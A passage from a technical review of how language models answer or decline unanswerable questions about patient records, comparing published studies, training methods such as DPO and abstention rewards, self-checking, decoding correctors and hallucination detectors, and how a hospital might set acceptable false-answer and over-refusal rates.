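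The written reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than the final answers did, which fits Liu and colleagues' results. But two pairs of models are a small sample, and both pairs are now old. Their training also introduced a reward for correctness and a set of mostly answerable problems at the same time, so the effects of the two cannot be separated in the 24% figure.

Larger models were not reliably better at declining. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no change in average abstention across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues found that results improved with size within two families of reasoning models, for example from 47.2% for Qwen3-8B to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B. Size may help with some kinds of unanswerable question, but it does not reliably make up for training that never rewards declining.

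A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, and needless abstentions did not rise much. Training on answers therefore seems to change the model's default behaviour without removing its ability to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as a deeper weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. The models almost never abstained on MediQ, a medical dataset in their collection whose questions leave out patient details.

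*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanation more directly by tuning Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with supplied passages. In one version, every training response was an answer. In two others, "I don't know" replaced 400 of the answers, chosen at random in one and only from questions with insufficient passages in the other.

| Training of Mistral 7B | MuSiQue: abstained | MuSiQue: wrong answers | HotPotQA: abstained | HotPotQA: wrong answers |
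|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further tuning | 11.8% | 59.4% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Answers only | 0% | 68.6% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 1.2% | 75.8% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient passages | 2.2% | 74.8% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

As predicted, tuning on answers alone eliminated abstention on both question sets, after only one or two passes through the data. Contrary to the prediction, making a fifth of the examples abstentions restored very little of it, and the models still abstained less than before tuning.

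This result is a serious objection to the idea that developers only need to add some abstentions to the training data, though the experiment's design made that approach less likely to work. Joren and colleagues report that training was unstable and that saved versions of the model behaved very differently from one another. They kept the version with the most correct answers, a rule that can favour versions that answer everything. They also trained only a small set of added weights. A longer run that selected for abstention as well as accuracy might have produced a different result.

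There is little evidence on how medical tuning affects abstention. On MedLoCoMo, the two versions of MedGemma gave somewhat fewer false answers than the Gemma models of the same size. One would expect the opposite, because much of the usual tuning material consists of exam questions, which always have an answer. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) compared HuatuoGPT-o1-7B with the general model Qwen2.5-7B on altered medical evidence. HuatuoGPT was no more likely than Qwen to question absurd evidence, and in several examples it accepted a treatment that Qwen questioned. But HuatuoGPT had also received reasoning training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the medical content.

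### Text that is close to the answer

A report full of kidney measurements may lead a model to answer a question about kidney function even if the report contains no creatinine value. Joren and colleagues studied this effect using the concept of sufficient context. A context is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, though that answer may be false because the context may be wrong. This is close to the definition of an answerable question used for clinical records.

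They labelled 115 difficult general questions by hand, and found that 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. Many of the insufficient contexts contained closely related material, such as the name of the person in the question. The table shows how five models responded. Gemma 27B, from Google's Gemma 2 family, is the only open model.

| Model | Sufficient context: wrong answer | Insufficient context: wrong answer | Insufficient context: correct answer | Insufficient context: abstained |
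|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 9.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 9.6% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 7.7% | 73.1% |

For questions about a patient's record, the correct answers in the fourth column would also count as false, because the context did not support them. By that standard, the false-answer rate was 44% for Gemma (23 of 52 questions), 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 38% for GPT-4o.

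Gemma abstained far more often when the context was insufficient, on 29 of 52 questions compared with 2 of 63 when it was sufficient. It answered wrongly on a quarter of the questions with sufficient context and 34.6% of those without, but with so few questions the difference could be chance. Gemma also often failed with sufficient context on larger sets, where a language model judged whether each context was sufficient, so related text that lacks the answer cannot be the whole explanation for its errors. On FreshQA, it correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions with sufficient context, compared with 89.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

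Joren and colleagues also report that models abstained less when they received retrieved passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. They suggest that any context makes a model more confident. But Gemini's figures appear to come from FreshQA, where 77.4% of the contexts were sufficient, so most of its new answers may have been appropriate. A proper test would compare insufficient context with no context on the same questions.

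Wang and colleagues ran something close to such a test with patient records, and their results only partly fit the explanation. DeepSeek-V3 gave more false answers with the full conversation than with only the latest visit, which is expected if related material makes models more likely to answer. But it gave the most false answers when it had no record at all. More text may increase false answers in some set-ups, but models can also give them without an irrelevant passage.

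Partial context can also make guessing worthwhile. In Joren and colleagues' larger tests, the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In other cases the model filled in the missing step from its training, and Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* describes insufficient context as sometimes still useful. A model that learned from general questions to answer despite insufficient context would be wrong to do the same with patient records, because its training cannot supply a particular patient's laboratory result.

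Mo and colleagues show how strongly supplied evidence can influence a model. They took 203 questions that compare medical treatments, each with summaries or full texts of clinical trials, and replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They then asked nine models, seven of them open, whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the replacement.

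The models mostly followed the altered trials as if they were real. A language-model judge found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 outputs. Some responses explained the absurdity away, including one that suggested "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. A prompt asking for scepticism made the models choose "Uncertain" more often, but replacing the real treatment raised the rate of "Uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

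In a further experiment, Mo and colleagues trained a probe to separate everyday objects from medical treatments, then used it to track how Qwen2.5-7B represented the word "toaster" as it read trials in which a toaster was the treatment. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classed the toaster as a treatment. Inserting "toaster" into unrelated trial sentences did not have the same effect, so medical vocabulary alone cannot explain the change.

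None of the sampled outputs counted as a refusal, but the models could still abstain by choosing "Uncertain". Under the sceptical prompt they did so fairly often, at rates mostly below 40%. More importantly, the evidence was implausible but not missing. Every original question had trials that answered it, and the altered trials answered the altered question. A model that reported the altered trials' result was being faithful to its context, as a doctor asks when requiring answers from the report alone.

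The condition without any trials is closer to an unanswerable clinical question. The models answered "Uncertain" more often in this condition, but less so in free text than when it was a listed option. In one free-text response, GPT-5-mini compared the nerve agent sarin with support for patients managing their own illness. It described improvements in both groups and no statistically significant difference between them, although it had been given no study.

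### How much the decoder design explains

A decoder can invent answers and get stuck in loops because it writes freely, while an encoder only marks passages. This difference does not show that the decoder design makes a model answer when it should decline.

An encoder can also give false answers, and how often it does so depends heavily on its training. After training on emrQA, BERT declined essentially every RadQA question. Training the same architecture on the original SQuAD gives it no examples of when to decline, because every question in that dataset has an answer. Reading the text in both directions does not by itself set the right balance between these extremes.

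Slobodkin and colleagues tested two encoder-decoder models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, and the decoder model OPT-IML. With an ordinary prompt, all three answered most of the unanswerable questions. The F1 scores below measure how well each model's responses identified those questions.

| Model | Architecture | SQuAD 2.0, ordinary prompt | SQuAD 2.0, with hint | MuSiQue, ordinary prompt | MuSiQue, with hint |
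|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B) | Encoder-decoder | 37.3 | 91.5 | 8.2 | 74.7 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | Encoder-decoder | 46.3 | 92.3 | 6.8 | 67.3 |
| OPT-IML (30B) | Decoder | 43.9 | 85.4 | 17.1 | 54.1 |

The decoder did no worse than the other models without the hint, but it improved less when the hint was added to the prompt. The architecture could explain this, but so could the models' differences in size, pretraining text and instruction data. For example, a model trained on SQuAD-style abstentions would respond better to a hint about them.

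Kalai and colleagues' theory is another reason to doubt that next-token prediction is the root cause. Their lower bound on errors applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it generates text one word at a time. They accept that a particular architecture can add further errors. The theory does not address how a trained encoder with a no-answer score would compare on a radiology report.

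Comparisons that favour encoders usually give them training on the task, which can matter a great deal. *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA* (Sengupta, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested encoders trained on SQuAD on specialised text without further training. BERT's word-overlap F1 was 88.3 on SQuAD, 42.1 on medical literature about COVID-19 and 15.0 on legal contracts. RoBERTa, a similar encoder pretrained on much more text, scored 90.0, 40.2 and 7.7 on the same three datasets. On the medical set, BERT's answers averaged 29 characters while the reference answers averaged 93, possibly because BERT had learned the typical length of a SQuAD answer.

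These figures measure how well the encoders found answers, not how often they would have declined. They do undermine any comparison between an encoder tuned on RadQA and a decoder that was not trained on it, because much of the encoder's advantage could disappear on reports from another hospital or on a kind of question its training did not cover.

Sinha and McDonald's test comes closest to removing free generation while keeping the decoder. Their models still gave false answers when they had to quote the report, so requiring quotations can limit invention without making a model decline when it should. To isolate the effect of the architecture, researchers would have to train an encoder and a decoder of similar size on the same reports, with the same share of unanswerable questions, and make both answer by quotation. Until then, a hospital that replaces its decoder with an encoder can expect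 invented values to stop, but it may not see fewer false answers.

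## Prompts, training and checks that teach a model to decline

A hospital that keeps its decoder model can still change the prompt, train the model further or check its output. The value of each remedy depends on both how far it lowers the false-answer rate (FAR) and how far it raises the over-abstention rate (OAR), since a model that declined every question would have a FAR of zero but be useless. Several published remedies were evaluated only on accuracy or F1, so their effect on false answers is unknown.

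Prompts are the remedy that takes the least work. The unanswerable example that Sinha and McDonald tested lowered FAR but caused many needless refusals, while their consensus gate caused fewer. A system prompt also helped in AbstentionBench. Small models may respond weakly to prompts. When Machcha and colleagues removed a key fact from medical exam questions, worked examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's abstention rate only from 3.6% to 7.4%. A strict prompt can also make models decline many answerable questions, as Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found in *DeclineCraft* when they told models to answer questions about the video game Minecraft only from the supplied passages.

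### Training on preferred and rejected answers

Al Nahian and Kavuluru, in *RadQA-DPO* (2025), combined ordinary fine-tuning with preference training to build the T5 system that scored 0.775 on RadQA. Their preference method, direct preference optimization (DPO), works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on RadQA. The input is a report section and a question, and the target is either the exact words of the answer or "no answer".
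2. Collect wrong outputs. Al Nahian and Kavuluru trained a model on half of the training questions, had it answer all of them, and kept the outputs whose word-overlap F1 was below 0.9. They repeated this with the other half. In another version they made wrong outputs by rule, for example by cutting an answer short or taking the answer to a different question.
3. Pair each wrong output with the reference answer. For an unanswerable question, the rules pair the correct abstention with a passage from the report.
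4. Copy the fine-tuned model, freeze the copy, and train the original to favour the reference answers more strongly than the copy does.

The last step minimises this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻|*x*)] )

Here *x* is the report section with the question, *y*⁺ is the preferred output and *y*⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability the model in training assigns to an output, and π_ref is the probability the frozen copy assigns to it. The function σ(*a*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy.

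Suppose the frozen copy gives "no answer" a probability of 0.30 and "1.4 cm" a probability of 0.50 for the creatinine question (the figures are made up). Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.20, the loss with β = 0.5 falls to 0.37. But the loss would also fall if the probabilities dropped to 0.15 and 0.10, because the probability of "1.4 cm" would have dropped by a larger factor. DPO can therefore make one wrong answer rarer without making abstention more common.

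Preference training raised the F1 of Flan-T5-3B, the best of the three models, from 76.38 to 77.48. The share of outputs that exactly matched the reference, which includes correct abstentions, fell from 55.93% to 55.15%. The whole net gain in F1 therefore came from answers that only partly matched. These scores don't show whether FAR rose or fell, and Al Nahian and Kavuluru report neither FAR nor OAR. The preference pairs for unanswerable questions discourage false answers, but some of those for answerable questions discourage abstention.

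Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Developers mostly use DPO on decoder models, so the method should transfer, but this result does not show how much a decoder would gain on radiology reports.

### Rewards for declining and for naming what is missing

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small open decoder model, Qwen2.5-3B, to say "I don't know" and then explain what information is missing. They first fine-tuned it on about 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, roughly half of them unanswerable. They then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable, with these rewards:

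| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with a correct account of what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without one | −1 | 0.3 |

Every response in the required format earned one further point. A second small language model judged the explanations.

For each problem the model writes five responses, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If two responses to an unanswerable problem invent an answer and score 0, two decline without a correct explanation and score 0.3 each, and one declines with a correct explanation and scores 1, the average is 0.32. Training therefore makes only that last response more likely.

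The rewards imply a threshold for declining. Let *u* be the probability that a question has no answer and *p* the chance that the model answers correctly if it has one. For a model that can explain the gap, declining pays when

*u* > (1 + *p*) / (2 + *p*)

With *p* = 0.75, the threshold for declining is 0.64. Without the penalty for needless refusals, it would be 0.43, the same as under RadQA's scoring. A model that cannot explain what the context is missing should decline only above 0.85.

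The table shows results on the researchers' own test, Abstain-Test, for several versions of the model.

| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Declined, unanswerable | Declined and explained correctly, unanswerable | Declined, answerable | Correct, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
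| Abstain-R1 without the refusal penalty | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

Abstain-R1 declined far more unanswerable questions than the original model, while OAR rose by only 1.6 points. Removing the penalty made the model decline more questions, both answerable and unanswerable, as expected from the lower threshold. A prompt with five examples, one of them unanswerable, produced most of the improvement without any training.

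Training on unanswerable questions improved abstention but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by ten points compared with the version trained without them. Liang and colleagues conclude that the better abstention did not reduce accuracy on answerable questions, which is true in comparison with the original model.

Fine-tuning alone worked much better here than in Joren and colleagues' experiment with Mistral 7B, where a fifth of the training examples were abstentions. The larger share of unanswerable examples, or the explanations in them, may account for the difference. Abstain-Test is also an easy test, because it draws on the same question collections as the fine-tuning data. On Abstain-QA, which the model had not trained on, it declined 40.1% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30.0%, and OAR rose from 15.3% to 16.8%.

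Abstain-R1 declined 53% of the unanswerable medical questions in Abstain-Test, while the original model declined none. OAR rose from 5% to 11%. One question describes a 67-year-old woman with worsening vision loss but leaves out how it began, which part of her vision it affects and what the examination found. The other models compared tended to fill in such details and choose a diagnosis. Abstain-R1 replied that several causes were possible and named the missing information.

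A larger model may still be the better choice for a hospital that can run one. DeepSeek-V3, which did not have this training, declined only 21% of the unanswerable medical questions, but it answered 91% of the answerable ones correctly, compared with 43% for Abstain-R1. On reading-comprehension passages, the material most like a clinical report, DeepSeek-V3 declined 78% of the unanswerable questions and Abstain-R1 declined 76%. DeepSeek-V3 also declined fewer of the answerable questions on these passages, 15.5% compared with 29%.

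The reward for declining has to be set carefully. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers on medical exam questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the model then declined 41% of the questions. The same reward made Granite-3.3-2B decline every question. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone did not reduce hallucination, because the models wrote "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. Fine-tuning on examples of abstention first, as Liang and colleagues did, helps the model produce abstentions that can then be rewarded.

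Rewards might also reduce rambling after a refusal. Abstain-R1's responses became shorter on average during most of its training, and its reward encourages the model to add one useful thing after "I don't know". But Liang and colleagues did not count refusals that ran on or looped. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a more drastic design, in which a special abstention token ends generation as soon as the model selects it, and a fixed reward sets how often this happens. This prevents rambling after a refusal, but it also prevents the model from telling the doctor that the report covers the kidneys but not the ureters.

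### Asking the model to check its own answer

Self-checking needs no training. Liao and colleagues built one such method from BioMistral-7B's past errors. The model first answers a question about a patient's discharge summaries, then looks for the most important error in its answer. If it finds one, software retrieves an example from a similar patient's summary and the model writes a new answer. The model then checks the revision and keeps the original if the revision looks worse.

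The published gains range from 1.2 to 9.0 percentage points, after a correction for GPT-4o's marking errors. The uncorrected results look different.

| Model | Accuracy before and after, corrected | Accuracy before and after, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1% → 50.4% | 53.8% → 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% → 85.9% | 76.9% → 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% → 94.1% | 89.1% → 90.1% |
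| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% → 92.8% | 88.7% → 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% → 98.0% | 92.4% → 93.4% |

The correction is

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154)

where 0.954 is the share of right answers that GPT-4o accepted and 0.154 is the share of wrong answers that it accepted. The second figure comes from only 13 wrong answers. The accuracies before self-checking fit this formula, but those after it do not. Applied to the uncorrected results, the formula gives gains of about 6 points for DeepSeek, 5 for Qwen2.5 and 1 each for Llama and Qwen3, and a loss of about 4 for BioMistral. The corrected column shows each model's best result, so the two columns may describe different settings.

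BioMistral therefore either improved slightly, by an amount that could be chance, or got worse. Liao and colleagues give two reasons. Its context window is short, so a long discharge summary leaves little room for the instructions and the example. It also could not identify its own mistakes, and when asked to, it often wrote unrelated biomedical text. The remedy thus failed on the model whose errors supplied the examples, partly because the model produced the kind of output that a hospital would want to prevent.

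Without self-checking, most models performed the same or slightly worse when the prompt included examples of a correct answer, a corrected error or both. Self-checking made responses take about three times as long, for example 17 seconds instead of 5 for Qwen2.5.

Every question in this test had a reference answer, so the gains do not show how self-checking affects FAR. Self-checking could worsen it. If a model first wrote "The report contains no creatinine value" and then judged the missing number to be an error, it might supply one in its revision.

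A related check did reduce abstention in the Minecraft test. Thakur and colleagues let models judge whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and request up to two more searches. The unanswerable questions concerned features added to the game's documentation after the searchable documents were collected. Compared with a single search, the extra rounds lowered the rate of correct abstention by 10 points on average, to 46.4%, and raised accuracy on answerable questions by less than one point.

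Thakur and colleagues also counted a model as failing when it denied that an unfamiliar item existed. The clinical equivalent is treating a finding as absent because the record doesn't mention it. A check that accepts any negative reply as an abstention would miss this error.

### Correcting token scores during generation

Other methods change the model's token scores as it writes. A decoder computes its scores through a stack of layers, and software can also read provisional scores from the earlier ones. The corrector in Dong, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Route, Don't Fix*, favours tokens whose scores rise towards the final layer:

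*z*′ = *z* + *g* × [0.3(*z* − *z*₇) + 0.3(*ẑ* − *z*)]

Here *z* is a token's final score, *z*₇ is its score at layer 7, and *ẑ* is its score extrapolated one layer beyond the last. The factor *g* rises from 0 to 1 with the model's uncertainty about the next token. If a token's score is 2 at layer 7, 6 at the last layer and 6.5 when extrapolated, and *g* is 0.5, its final score rises by about 0.68. When the model is almost certain of the next token, *g* is close to 0 and the score barely changes.

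The table shows how many points the corrector added to accuracy, or removed from it, when the researchers applied it to every question.

| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +11.4 | +10.0 | −0.5 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | +0.9 | +0.6 | −65.8 |
| PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe, from research abstracts) | −1.2 | +1.0 | −19.6 |
| MedHallu (free-text medical answers) | +10.7 | +11.8 | +4.4 |

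On the two tests with fixed answer options, the Llama models usually gave nearly all the probability to one option before correction, so the corrector could change little. It would have equally little effect if a model gave nearly all the probability to an invented creatinine value.

A method meant to reduce hallucination lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on MedQA from 66.8% to 0.9%. Dong and colleagues suggest that provisional scores from Qwen's earlier layers may be unreliable, or that layer numbers chosen for a 28-layer Llama model do not suit a 48-layer one. In free text, Qwen's corrected answers began coherently but deteriorated towards the end. The MedHallu score rose despite this, because the software accepted any answer whose overall meaning was close enough to the reference.

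The proposed solution is a router that applies the corrector only when the question is not clinical, the model is uncertain and its scores follow a steady trend across the later layers. This prevents the collapse on MedQA, but only because the router never applies the corrector to clinical questions. It also loses nearly all of the gain on MedHallu. None of the four tests measured abstention, so there is no evidence that the corrector lowers FAR.

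### Marking unsupported words afterwards

Software can also look for unsupported words in a finished text. Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, run a summary through an open model twice, with and without the patient's record, and compare the probabilities that the model gives to each token. One of their measures is

log *p*(token with the record) − log *p*(token without it)

If the "1.4" in "a 1.4 cm cyst" has a probability of 0.80 with the ultrasound report and 0.02 without it, the difference in natural log probability is 3.7, which suggests that the number comes from the report. If the "1.1" in an invented creatinine sentence has a probability of 0.20 with or without the report, the difference is 0. A trained classifier combines this measure with hundreds of others, such as the model's attention to the record, and gives each token an uncertainty score.

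Xiao and colleagues tested the method on 100 doctor-written and 100 model-written discharge summaries, in which medical experts had marked every unsupported passage. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, averaged over all levels of strictness. A random ranking would score about 0.07 on the doctors' summaries and 0.02 on the models'. On the doctors' summaries, the best score was 0.60, compared with 0.09 for the strongest older method using the same model, Mistral-7B. On the model-written summaries, the kind a hospital would need to check, the corresponding scores were 0.31 and 0.21.

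At 0.31, most flags would be false alarms on average. However, the method processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, while methods that sample many outputs took about seven hours. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also gave better results than the 70-billion-parameter ones, which suits a hospital with modest hardware.

Xiao and colleagues did not test their detector on answers to questions. If a model gave the cyst's width, 1.4, as the creatinine, the number could look well supported because the record would make "1.4" more likely. A correct answer that creatinine is missing might look unsupported, since no passage in the report directly states it. A hospital would have to measure both errors before it let such a detector block answers.

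### Choosing an operating point locally

An operating point is the pair of FAR and OAR at which a system runs. Prompts, rewards and thresholds all move it, and the best choice depends on the hospital's own questions. If Abstain-R1's medical results held there, training would lower FAR by 53 points and raise OAR by 6. The effect on 1,000 questions would depend heavily on how many were unanswerable:

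| Share of unanswerable questions | False answers prevented | Needless refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 133 | 45 |
| 5% | about 27 | 57 |

A hospital therefore needs a sample of real questions from its own staff, which clinicians have labelled as answerable or unanswerable under one agreed standard of support. The sample should include near misses and missing details as well as topics the record never mentions, with separate results for each kind.

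The people responsible for the system's clinical use then set a maximum FAR. This maximum can differ between tasks, for example between filling in form fields for later review and answering a doctor directly. The hospital can use one part of the sample to choose the setting with the lowest OAR among those that don't exceed the maximum. It should confirm both rates on questions that weren't used to choose the setting.

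Results from small samples can be unreliable. Dong and colleagues set one of their router's thresholds with 15 prompts. When they simulated other samples of 15 for the smallest Llama model, 82% of those samples would have switched the corrector off. Even with 300 unanswerable questions, 15 false answers would give a FAR of 5% with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. The interval would be wider if many of the questions came from the same reports.

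The two rates do not measure rambling or repetition, so a hospital whose system replies in free text also has to check the text after each abstention. Under the same settings, it should measure response time and accuracy on answerable questions. Any change to the weights, compression, prompt, chat template or search software can move the operating point, so the hospital should retest after each one.
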